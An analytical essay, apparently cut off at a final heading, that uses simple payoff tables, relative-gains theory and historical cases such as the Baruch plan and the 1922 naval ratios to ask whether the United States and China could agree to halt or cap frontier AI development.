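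In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium mines, and would send inspectors into every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

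Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it went no further.

On paper, Baruch's plan ended with both states at the same limit (the last row of the table), which favours the follower. The Soviets objected to the steps in between. Moscow would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs. Even after the bombs were scrapped, American scientists would have known how to build more. Similarly, an AI developer that deleted its best model would still have the chips and the staff who know how to train another.

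Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, so it had good reason to expect to catch up. But it is hard to tell from this case how much the fear of being fixed in second place mattered, because Stalin would probably have refused foreign inspectors on any terms. Historians also still argue over whether Baruch expected Moscow to agree.

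### The Washington naval ratios

Japan agreed to a lower rank in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the total tonnage of the largest American, British and Japanese warships in the ratio 5:5:3. Tokyo had asked for 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, partly because American codebreakers had read its instructions to its negotiators and knew how far it would give way. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific.

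Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the ratio because Japan could not outbuild the United States. He thought an open race would leave Japan with ruinous bills and much less than 60%. He was in the position of a follower that expects to finish the race below 0.75, for which signing is also the better choice in the table.

Many naval officers never accepted his reasoning and saw the ratio as an insult and a danger, whatever the alternative. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended the limits to smaller warships. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In January 1936 its delegates walked out of the next naval conference when the other powers refused equal limits, and the ratios lapsed at the end of that year.

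A follower can accept second place when it expects to do worse by racing, but the agreement then depends on that forecast and on the politicians who believe it. The naval ratios still held for 14 years, far longer than most current proposals for an AI pause would require. But they limited battleships, which other countries could easily count because each took years to build in a dock that a naval attaché could see. Nobody has found a comparable measure of AI.

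### Letting the follower catch up to a ceiling

One remedy is to set limits that bind the leader first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed that Washington and Beijing lead a coalition of states that would limit the size of training runs and curb dangerous research, while letting people keep the safe AI applications they have today. Whether such limits would lock in the ranking depends on their wording. If each state froze where it stood, the follower would have −5. If both accepted a ceiling at the leader's present level of 0.5 and the follower was free to reach it, each would end with 20 × 0.5 = 10.

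For a follower that expects to draw level in a race, the ceiling cuts the loss from 25 to 10, before counting the shared danger. If the danger is 15 per programme, the race is worth −10 to the follower and the ceiling is worth 10. The same values apply to a leader that expects the follower to catch up, so it should also agree to the ceiling. A leader that expects to stay ahead, at 1.0 to the follower's 0.7, values the race at 44 − 30 = 14. It would refuse a ceiling worth 10 but accept a freeze worth 22.

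The leader also has to stop while its rival keeps building. Until the follower reaches the ceiling, the leader cannot tell whether it intends to stop there. Beijing would notice that a ceiling on models leaves the ninefold difference in computing power in place, and might ask for chips as well.

### Paying the follower in technology

A leader can instead offer the follower something for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models such a bargain. Two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and one is some number of discoveries ahead. Any discovery may bring transformative AI, which ends the race and benefits the winner at the loser's expense. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states.

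Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the terms, both go back to racing. The leader becomes certain of reaching the breakthrough first, the follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

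In their worked case, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that alone has it, or 0.45 to each state if both do. A period of research costs 1 and does expected harm of 0.25 to each side. It has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner of the race then gets 1 per period and the loser pays 4. Whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the gap:

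- **One discovery.** The follower breaks the bargain, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- **Two discoveries.** Both keep to it.
- **Three or more.** The leader breaks it, because the follower is no longer enough of a threat to be worth paying.

Lowering the stakes doesn't help the two sides reach a bargain. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the follower became willing to accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader refused at every gap because it no longer had enough to fear. Cash can't always substitute for shared technology either. A follower that takes money and stops research falls further behind each year, until the leader can safely stop paying. The follower foresees this and goes back to racing before that point, so the leader has less reason to start paying. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough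 to punish a leader that breaks its word.

Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology, but states without the bomb objected to being permanently divided from those that had it. The final text of 1968 added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology with them. The results are mixed, and Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, but that countries signing the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

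The model's numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how many "discoveries" separate American and Chinese AI, and Stafford and Trager leave open how governments would measure the gap. The bargain works only within a narrow range of gaps, which is worrying when the real gap is uncertain and changing. A more basic objection for China is that the bargain guarantees the leader's victory. Only the follower stops, so it agrees in advance to come second in the contest that matters most, and Goldstein and Salib think Beijing will refuse to do that. Many of the states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little prospect of building a bomb, whereas China is already a strong contender in AI.

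### Using pressure

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten China with throttling, or deliberately holding back Chinese AI, and to use the threat to obtain a mutual deal, which their subtitle summarises as "Trade Throttling for Pacing". In the table, the threat works by changing the follower's forecast. A follower that expects to finish at 1.0 loses 25 by halting. If throttling would hold it to 0.6, the race is worth 20 × 0.6 − 80 × 0.4 = −20, so a halt at −5 is better.

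The threat to throttle the follower is weakened because throttling also improves the leader's forecast. With the follower at 0.6, the leader expects 20 + 80 × 0.4 = 52 from a race and only 22 from the halt. Even with a shared danger of 15 per programme, the race is worth 52 − 30 = 22 to the leader, the same as the halt, and a harsher throttle would make it prefer to race. The threat is therefore most useful to a leader that fears the shared danger enough to want a halt anyway, and Beijing has little reason to believe that the present administration fears it that much.

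Beall thinks pressure is already working. He wrote that the first American talks with China on AI, in Geneva in 2024, produced nothing because Washington had no leverage. When he visited Beijing, his hosts complained about export controls, then limits on renting computing power abroad, then blacklisted companies, before asking to discuss managed risk. That order fits the idea that pressure made them willing to talk. But China can also do without some of what Washington withholds. In January 2026 the administration lifted its outright ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to a commentary in The Washington Times, the commerce secretary later testified that no sales had gone through and that China's own policy was an obstacle.

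A threat of this kind also gains the leader nothing unless the leader is willing to lift it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American technology controls as at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement. Goldstein and Salib's exchange needs some of each, because the controls must be tight enough to lower Beijing's hopes and Washington must be prepared to loosen them in return for restraint. Amodei and Beall want to keep the controls whatever happens on safety, and Beall would tighten them. That might hold China back, but it would leave Washington with nothing to offer a follower in exchange for stopping.

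## When a lead in AI becomes coercive power

In the basic table, being ahead is worth 80, but the table doesn't show what a state would do with its lead. Much of that value has to come from conversion, which means turning an AI lead into power to coerce other states. If a leader can't make its rival give anything up, the rival loses only some pride and some sales by falling behind, so a government has much less to fear from stopping alone.

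### Powell's argument

Realists and liberal institutionalists had mostly traced their disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the constraints that states face, above all the cost of using force. In his model states care only about their own absolute gains, and they may still turn down a deal because a partner would gain more. The argument has four steps:

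1. A deal makes both states better off, but one of them gains more.
2. That state turns its extra gain into military strength, which raises its chance of winning a war.
3. If war is cheap enough, it attacks, and its partner loses more than the deal ever brought.
4. The partner foresees this and refuses the deal.

If war is expensive enough to leave an attacker worse off, the partner can safely accept the smaller share. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) compares this to how economists treat firms. They assume that a monopolist and a shopkeeper with fifty competitors both want profit, and attribute the difference in their behaviour to the market.

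Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies* (1999), later wrote down simple payoffs for such a war. The winner takes a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and both pay the cost of fighting. A state with a 60% chance of victory and a war cost of 0.2 therefore expects 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.4. In general:

payoff from attacking = chance of victory − cost of war

Suppose two states split the prize evenly, so each has 0.5 without fighting. One then gains a lead that raises its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.6.

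| Cost of war to each side | Leader's payoff from war | Follower's payoff from war | Each side's payoff from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **0.05** | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Suppose each side has 0.5 in peace, and a war would give the leader 0.6 and the follower 0.4, minus what the war costs each of them. If war costs 0.2, the leader would get only 0.4 by attacking, so it stays at peace. If war costs 0.05, it would get 0.55, so it does better by attacking, although its lead is the same size. Now suppose the lead came from a deal that also brought the follower 0.02. If war costs 0.2, the follower should sign, because it ends up with 0.52. If war costs 0.05, the leader would attack and the follower would end up with 0.02 + 0.35 = 0.37, so it should refuse, even if it doesn't care about rank.

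The leader may be able to win concessions without fighting. If war costs each side 0.05, the follower would be better off conceding up to 0.15 than fighting, and the leader would rather fight than accept less than 0.05. At a cost of 0.2, the leader has no believable threat, because both sides know that war would leave it worse off than peace. A lead gives power over an equal partner only if it adds more to the chance of victory than the war would cost. Once war costs 0.5 or more, no lead is large enough, since even certain victory would bring no more than peace does.

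On this account, the positional value *p* in the basic formula depends on how much a state would lose by using force. If an AI lead gave no coercive power, *p* might be 10 instead of 80. A state would then lose 30 by stopping alone and 20 by stopping together with its rival. It would gain from stopping alone once the expected harm from each programme passed 30, compared with 100 in the basic table.

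Powell also separated the cost of war from the advantage of striking first. Suppose that two equal states each win 65% of the time if they attack and 35% of the time if the other side does. At a cost of 0.05, attacking yields 0.6 and being attacked yields 0.3. At a cost of 0.2, the payoffs are 0.45 and 0.15. The gap is 0.3 either way, but attacking beats an even split, worth 0.5, only at the lower cost. AI could therefore make war more likely without giving anyone a lead, if it helped whichever side attacked first to blind the other. A halt that kept two rivals exactly level would not remove that danger if existing systems already had this effect.

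### Grieco's reply

Grieco replied to Powell two years later in the exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. His 1988 article had stressed one of them, that today's partner may be a more formidable enemy later. A government knows roughly how much it would lose in a war this year, but has to guess how much it would lose in a war ten years from now.

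The worked example shows how much that guess matters. Suppose war costs 0.2 today and the deal would bring the follower 0.02. If the cost of war later falls to 0.05, the leader attacks and the follower loses 0.15. The follower should therefore refuse the deal if it puts the chance of this above 0.02 ÷ 0.15, or about 13%. Few governments could rule out a 13% chance that AI will greatly lower the cost of some kind of attack.

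States also care who gains more when they have no thought of fighting each other. Michael Mastanduno's 1991 study of American policy towards Japan, a close ally, found officials worrying about relative gains in fighter aircraft and satellites. A military lead can also bring benefits in peacetime. In Fearon's model (*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, 2018), arms help a state deter attack and take territory, but they also influence how states settle their other disputes. An American lead in military AI might affect a bargain over Taiwan or the South China Sea without any fighting.

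Powell's mechanism survives these objections, since even Fearon's states bargain knowing that war is possible. But the objections undermine the conclusion that a government can ignore an AI gap because war is currently too costly. They leave *p* above 10, by an amount that depends on what the leading state could do.

### What conversion would take

A state that wanted to turn an AI lead into power over a rival as strong as China or the United States would need all of the following:

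- **A large enough gap.** Slightly better systems may give only slightly better weapons and plans.
- **Enough time.** The leader has to use its advantage before the rival catches up.
- **Use in forces and industry.** A clever design has to become drones, missiles or software that soldiers know how to use, often in large numbers.
- **A way past nuclear retaliation.** Otherwise the war costs more than any prize.
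- **A credible threat.** The rival has to believe that the leader would act, and that it would stop if the rival gave in.

If each of these had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that opened a very large gap would also be likely to speed up manufacturing and find new ways to track submarines. The estimate could therefore be well above 17% for someone who expects such a system, and well below it for someone who doesn't.

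If the American lead is only a few months, there seems to be little time to turn it into coercive power. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, asked what could happen in six months that would put the winner in a categorically different position. He also doubted that anyone would know when a country had reached human-level AI.

He also pointed to China's industrial advantage. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, and the United States about 34,000. If a war depended on which side could build more drones, an American lead in AI models would first have to make up for that difference.

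Preventing nuclear retaliation is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the leader is certain to win, the war itself does harm equal to 5% of the prize's value, and a nuclear strike on the leader's cities would do harm equal to 50 times that value. Attacking then beats an even split of the prize only if the chance of such a strike is below 0.9%. If the rival has 100 warheads ready to launch and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through. To bring that below 0.9%, the leader would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each warhead, and would have to trust that figure without having tested it in a real war.

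The leader could make a smaller demand, over trade or a reef, expecting that the rival wouldn't risk its own destruction to resist it. But the rival might still refuse, because it knows that the leader would be running the same risk.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. In September 1945 James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement.

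Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though not the type that could carry atomic bombs. It beat the blockade by flying in supplies, and Moscow lifted it in May 1949.

Washington had limited means of using its nuclear monopoly. By the historian David Alan Rosenberg's count, it had about 50 bombs in July 1948, none of them assembled, and about 30 aircraft fitted to drop them. Assembling one bomb took 39 men more than two days. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The monopoly easily met the first condition for turning a lead into coercive power, but the armed forces were not ready to make full use of it. It probably fell short on credibility too, since few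 people believed that Truman would destroy Moscow over Prague.

The monopoly may still have had effects that are hard to see. Soviet forces harassed the aircraft supplying Berlin but never tried to shoot them down, and Stalin did not send his army west. Fear of the bomb is one possible reason. That would be deterrence, the use of a threat to keep things as they are. Coercing a rival into giving something up is harder, because the rival has to back down in public.

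Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested this on a much larger set of cases in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They used data on more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats by other states about 32%. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons made threats more effective. Their explanation, which resembles Powell's argument, is that targets doubt nuclear threats because the weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and using them would do enormous harm to the state that used them.

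Scholars have raised several objections to this result:

- Nuclear states may pick harder fights. The United States demanded in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait, and Iraq refused, but few weaker states would have made that demand at all.
- A weak state may give way before anyone threatens it, and such successes never enter the data.
- The number of warheads may matter more than simply having them. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads got what it wanted a little over half the time, and the other side about one time in six. Critics replied that he had counted several pairs of states from one crisis as separate cases.

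The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be that a state with better AI could make limited attacks. It could switch off a port for a day and threaten to do worse, whereas a nuclear threat is all-or-nothing. A state has less to lose from a limited attack, so the threat is easier to believe. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that an overwhelming weapon does not by itself make other states obey, but weaker evidence about a lead that a state could use for limited attacks.

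### Cyber, cryptography and the Iran war

Events in 2026 give some direct evidence about such uses. In April, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

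Seven months is longer than Bessent's estimate of the whole American lead, so one company's release briefly opened a strategically significant gap. But a government can't easily use that gap for coercion. If it describes the flaw it would exploit, the rival can repair it, and if it doesn't, the rival may think it is bluffing. Defenders can also use the model to find flaws, and Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Breaking into a power company would hurt a rival badly but wouldn't disable the rival's missiles.

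On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint Statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms. The two companies had told the American government first and saw no immediate threat to the public.

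A secret of this kind could be very useful to a state, as codebreaking was to the United States in its naval talks with Japan. A government that could read a nuclear rival's messages might also learn where some of the rival's forces were. But two companies reached the results at about the same time, which suggests that a third could as well. Both said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American encryption standards, which a rival could adopt. The advantage would last only until the rival changed its codes, and the leader would lose it by using it openly.

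The Iran war, which began in February 2026, comes closest to showing armed forces using AI. Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

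Militaries have already used AI in combat on a large scale, with terrible mistakes. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten American cities. A commander who hits 950 of 1,000 targets in Iran has succeeded, but in a war with China the 50 missed targets might include missiles aimed at Los Angeles. Faster targeting also puts more pressure on a nuclear-armed rival to launch early in a crisis, for fear of losing its weapons. That makes a war more damaging for both sides and a leader's threat to start one less believable.

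### Whether a lead could be decisive

People who expect a lead in AI to become coercive power usually have in mind systems much more powerful than today's. They speak of a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as enough superiority for "complete world domination". Their reasoning starts from AI that can do the work of human researchers. Large numbers of such systems would speed up science and industry, especially AI research, so a small lead could grow into a large one within months. The leader could then design new weapons, disable its rival's missiles and intercept any that were left. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay made this case. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state alone with such a system might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". The comparison is weaker than it looks,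 because Cortés had help from tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough. They imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. People who want to race seem to assume that some rung gives power over everyone below it, including a rival one rung down. It may be that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a long lead, and they give several reasons why that is hard to get:

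- Each further gain from more computing power and data may be smaller than the last, so catching up is easier than pushing ahead.
- A follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which saves it much of the work.
- Spies can steal a finished model. On a scale of five security levels, where the fifth would stop the best-resourced state hackers, most observers place AI companies at two or three.
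- A rival that saw itself falling badly behind could sabotage the leader's programme or attack it.

They accept that self-improving AI could overturn the first of these if each system found better training methods for the next and the gains did not shrink, but they call the question open. Stealing a model also helps a rival only if the rival can run it, and China's shortage of computing power would limit how much work a stolen model could do.

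Whether a lead can be decisive also matters for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as resting on a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing while the other side halts is worth more than both sides halting. If a lead could not be decisive, racing alone might be worth less than a mutual halt, and the race would become a trust dilemma. They add that a race needs a finishing line, as nobody speaks of a "GDP race", and without a decisive advantage the loser can recover.

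Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects the technology to arrive in "a thousand incremental steps" and to be strong in some fields and weak in others, with each advantage taking years to turn into drugs, factories or weapons. No single moment would then offer one state the chance to dominate the rest. But his argument depends on a forecast about speed. If AI takes over most AI research, a thousand steps could take one year instead of ten. Factories and soldiers would adapt more slowly, so the leader might have an excellent design for a missile defence long before it had built one.

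### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fear alone will stop anyone from reaching a decisive advantage. A rival would fear that the leader might use its system against others or lose control of it. They expect the rival to act first by corrupting training runs and, if necessary, damaging the buildings and power supplies the programme relies on. Knowing this, no state would try for a monopoly. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous actors and staying competitive.

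In the basic table, developing alone while the rival holds back is worth 100. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of wrecking the programme and bringing the leader back to 0. The attempt is then worth 50 on average, still more than the 0 from a matched halt, so the risk of sabotage alone makes a bid for dominance less attractive but doesn't deter it. If the sabotage also set off a conflict that left the leader at −100, the attempt would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. So the threat deters only if it carries a serious risk of a war that the saboteur would also have to fight.

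Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already argued that the threat isn't believable. Neither country can destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and spies are unlikely to know a rival's progress well enough to justify a war. A state that finished first could also block the attack meant to stop it, so each side would feel pressed to strike early, on poor evidence. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate, while this plan depends on each side being ready to attack first.

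Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a well-resourced state could halt work in a particular data centre almost at once, and that nobody can currently prevent it. This can be reconciled with Mazarr's objection, because stopping one training run is much easier than stopping a country's whole programme, which could move the work elsewhere. Sabotage might therefore delay a leader by weeks or months, which would help a follower that is only a few months behind, but it is unlikely to hold back a determined leader for years. A government that relied on sabotage instead of an agreement would also have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk escalation.

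### Reassurance without renunciation

A leader could also keep its lead but try to make it less frightening. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, since it would require cutting the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to an acceptable level. But an adversary that believed it was possible might still go to war to prevent it. Private development of these systems does little to reassure adversaries. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

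An example with Powell's payoffs shows what reassurance could achieve. Suppose a follower and a leader are equally strong today and war costs 0.2, so attacking now would give the follower 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the follower waits, it keeps its 0.5 unless the leader comes to dominate it, which would leave it with 0.05. Waiting is better as long as the chance of domination is below 0.2 ÷ 0.45, or about 44%.

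That chance depends on three things that Patell and Guest think an adversary will be unsure of: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to crush the adversary. If the follower puts each at 80%, the chance of domination is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and it attacks. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 50%, the chance falls to 32% and it waits, so the leader does not have to convince it completely. Between nuclear powers, the loss from war would be far greater than 0.2, so it would take far more fear than this to provoke an open attack. The same reasoning applies to sabotage, where the losses are smaller.

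Patell and Guest describe two main kinds of reassurance. A state can send costly signals, such as public promises that would embarrass it if it broke them. Or it can give foreclosure guarantees, which would make domination very difficult or impossible even if it later wanted it. Costly signals run into two problems:

- **Power shift.** A penalty that matters now may look trivial to a state that AI has made immensely richer and stronger. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait for its advantage and then break its word.
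- **Type shift.** Leaders change, and so do their aims. An adversary may believe today's president and still fear the next one, or fear what great power would do to this one.

American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, especially if the country gained from it. Guarantees that physically prevent misuse avoid this problem, but many of them depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. At several points in the Cold War, Washington gave up some military advantage to calm its rival, designing its nuclear forces more for stability than for winning a war. But it faced a Soviet arsenal that could destroy the United States, and a state with a decisive advantage would face no such danger.

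Mazarr proposes a broader version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough not to fall far behind. Most importantly, each would protect its data centres, power grids and other vital systems so well that no surprise attack could succeed. In Powell's terms, such defences raise the cost of war and lower the attacker's chance of victory. They are more reliable than promises because they work whatever anyone intends and don't require trust.

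The plan's demand that neither side fall behind could undo some of this, since each may read the other's investment as a bid for dominance. Mazarr wrote early in 2026 that neither government seemed to think sudden defeat was near. Bessent's September warning about losing the race seemed to suggest otherwise. He may have been exaggerating, but Beijing has to decide whether he meant it.

Reassurance also does not reduce the shared danger, even between rivals that fully trust each other's intentions. But it might make a halt easier to sign, because a follower that has less to fear from being behind can accept a greater risk that the leader will cheat.

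## How the number of contenders changes the calculation

The examples so far have mostly involved two states, where one can gain ground only if the other loses it. When there are three, two can both gain ground on the third. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed with Grieco's realist argument that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but concluded that it matters much less once there are more than two.

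### Two partners among many

Suppose two states make a trade deal that brings each of them a gain of *g*, and nobody else gains anything. Each compares its gain with the average gain of all the other states. If there are N states altogether, a partner has N − 1 others to compare itself with, and only one of them has gained. Their average gain is *g* ÷ (N − 1), so the partner's relative gain is:

*g* − *g* ÷ (N − 1) = *g* × (N − 2) ÷ (N − 1)

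If two states each gain *g* from an agreement and any others gain nothing, each partner's relative gain is *g* minus the average gain of the other states. With two states this is zero, because the other side gained just as much. With three states it is half of *g*, and with five it is three-quarters. This calculation is an illustration and is simpler than Snidal's own model.

Adding a third state can also make a lopsided deal worth accepting. In Lieshout's example, a state gained 25 and its partner 60, which at k = 4 was worth −115 to the state in Grieco's formula. If there is a third state that gains nothing, the first state's two rivals gain 30 on average, and the deal is worth 25 − 4 × (30 − 25) = 5 to the first state, so it should accept. If it refuses and the third state takes its place on the same terms, its rivals gain 42.5 on average, which is worth −170 to it.

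Snidal added that concern for relative gains matters much less when the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. This claim is harder to accept for AI. A state that cared only about its own gains would stop alone once the expected harm from each programme, *d*, passed 20. At *k* = 4, it stops alone only when *d* passes 100. When *d* is between 20 and 100, concern for relative gains turns a case where both states would stop unprompted into a prisoner's dilemma.

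### Three replies

Grieco complained that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. In the exchange by Grieco and colleagues, Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions.

A weakness of the illustration is that its average gives every rival equal weight, which no government does. If the United States measures itself 90% against China and 10% against everybody else, a deal that brings both countries *g* gives it a relative gain of only 0.1*g*, however many small states there are. The number that matters is how many states a government fears, and it is usually low. Snidal allowed for this, as he thought relative gains might still shape cooperation when a few states are the most central ones.

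Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, objected to two unstated assumptions he saw in the work of Snidal and others. They compared gains in absolute amounts, when in his view states care about percentages. They also added states without asking where the new ones came from, when in his time the number was rising because existing states were breaking up.

An example shows how the two corrections work together. Suppose two rivals each have an output of 100, and a deal adds 10 to each, so both grow by 10%. One of them then splits into two halves of 50, and the intact state makes a similar deal with one half that adds 5 to each side. The intact state grows by 5%, its partner by 10% and the other half by nothing. Its rivals therefore grow by 5% on average, and the intact state makes no relative gain, just as before the split. Mosher concluded that relative-gains concerns can still block cooperation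 under many conditions as the number of states increases.

His point about break-ups has little bearing on AI, where a new contender would appear by catching up, but his point about percentages matters. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so a deal that gave both countries the same number of new chips would increase China's stock by a percentage about nine times as large.

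Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, agreed with Snidal, but for different reasons. He argued that alliances shift when there are several great powers, so a state can seldom make itself safer by reducing trade with one rival, and that an economic quarrel may turn a possible enemy into a real one. He found that relative economic gains had mattered little in Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and in American trade with Japan before the Second.

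Both pairs of countries then went to war. The United States was still selling Japan oil in the first half of 1941, a few months before Pearl Harbor. Liberman's cases are good evidence that governments with several rivals don't act as Grieco predicted, but they are weak evidence that those governments were right not to. His argument about alliances also applies poorly to AI. If one country pulled far ahead, the others could combine against it only if they had AI capability of their own to pool, and few countries have much.

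### Why renunciation is different from trade

Adding more states makes a mutual renunciation of frontier AI less attractive to a state concerned with relative gains, because the parties give up something that outsiders keep. More states have the opposite effect on trade, where partners gain something that outsiders don't.

If three equal contenders each measure themselves against the average of their two rivals, with *a* at 20 and *p* at 80 as in the basic table, each has 20 when all three develop. A state that stops alone loses 100, as before. If one rival also stops, the average rival is at 0.5, so the state has 80 × (0 − 0.5) = −40, a loss of 60. If all three stop, each has 0, a loss of 20.

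For two partners among N contenders, the loss is 20 + 80 × (N − 2) ÷ (N − 1). The fraction, which in the trade example was the share of the gain that a partner kept, is here the share of the positional loss that remains after one rival joins. One rival joining removes all of that loss when there are two contenders, but only a quarter of it when there are five.

Even this may be too hopeful, because a state that fears coercion has to worry about its strongest rival, not the average one. The table shows a state's loss on both measures.

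| Who stops | Loss measured against the average rival | Loss measured against the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| **The state alone** | 100 | 100 |
| **The state and one of its two rivals** | 60 | 100 |
| **All three** | 20 | 20 |

If a signatory measures its position against its strongest rival, a partner's restraint is worth nothing to it while an equally capable holdout, a contender outside the agreement, keeps developing frontier AI. A weaker holdout does less damage. If it gets only halfway from the agreed limit to where the frontier would have been, each signatory loses 20 + 80 × 0.5 = 60, and if it gets a tenth of the way, each loses 28. The loss from an agreement therefore depends heavily on how capable the best outsider can become while the agreement lasts.

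Meanwhile, the value of the holdout's position rises from 20 in the race to 100 once the other two stop, and the holdout also benefits from the safety they provide. In a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, a researcher points out that Snidal modelled only two states cooperating while others stood outside. The researcher disputes his conclusions for public goods (benefits that reach everyone, whether or not they contributed) when many states are involved and care about both kinds of gain. Reduced danger from AI is such a public good.

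A third contender strengthens the case for a complete halt but greatly weakens the case for an incomplete one. If three programmes each do expected harm of *d*, racing is worth 20 − 3*d* to each state. A halt by all three is better than racing once *d* is above 6.7, compared with 10 when there are two programmes. A halt by only two of the three is better for those two only when *d* is above 30, or above 50 if they measure themselves against the strongest rival.

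### More teams in a race

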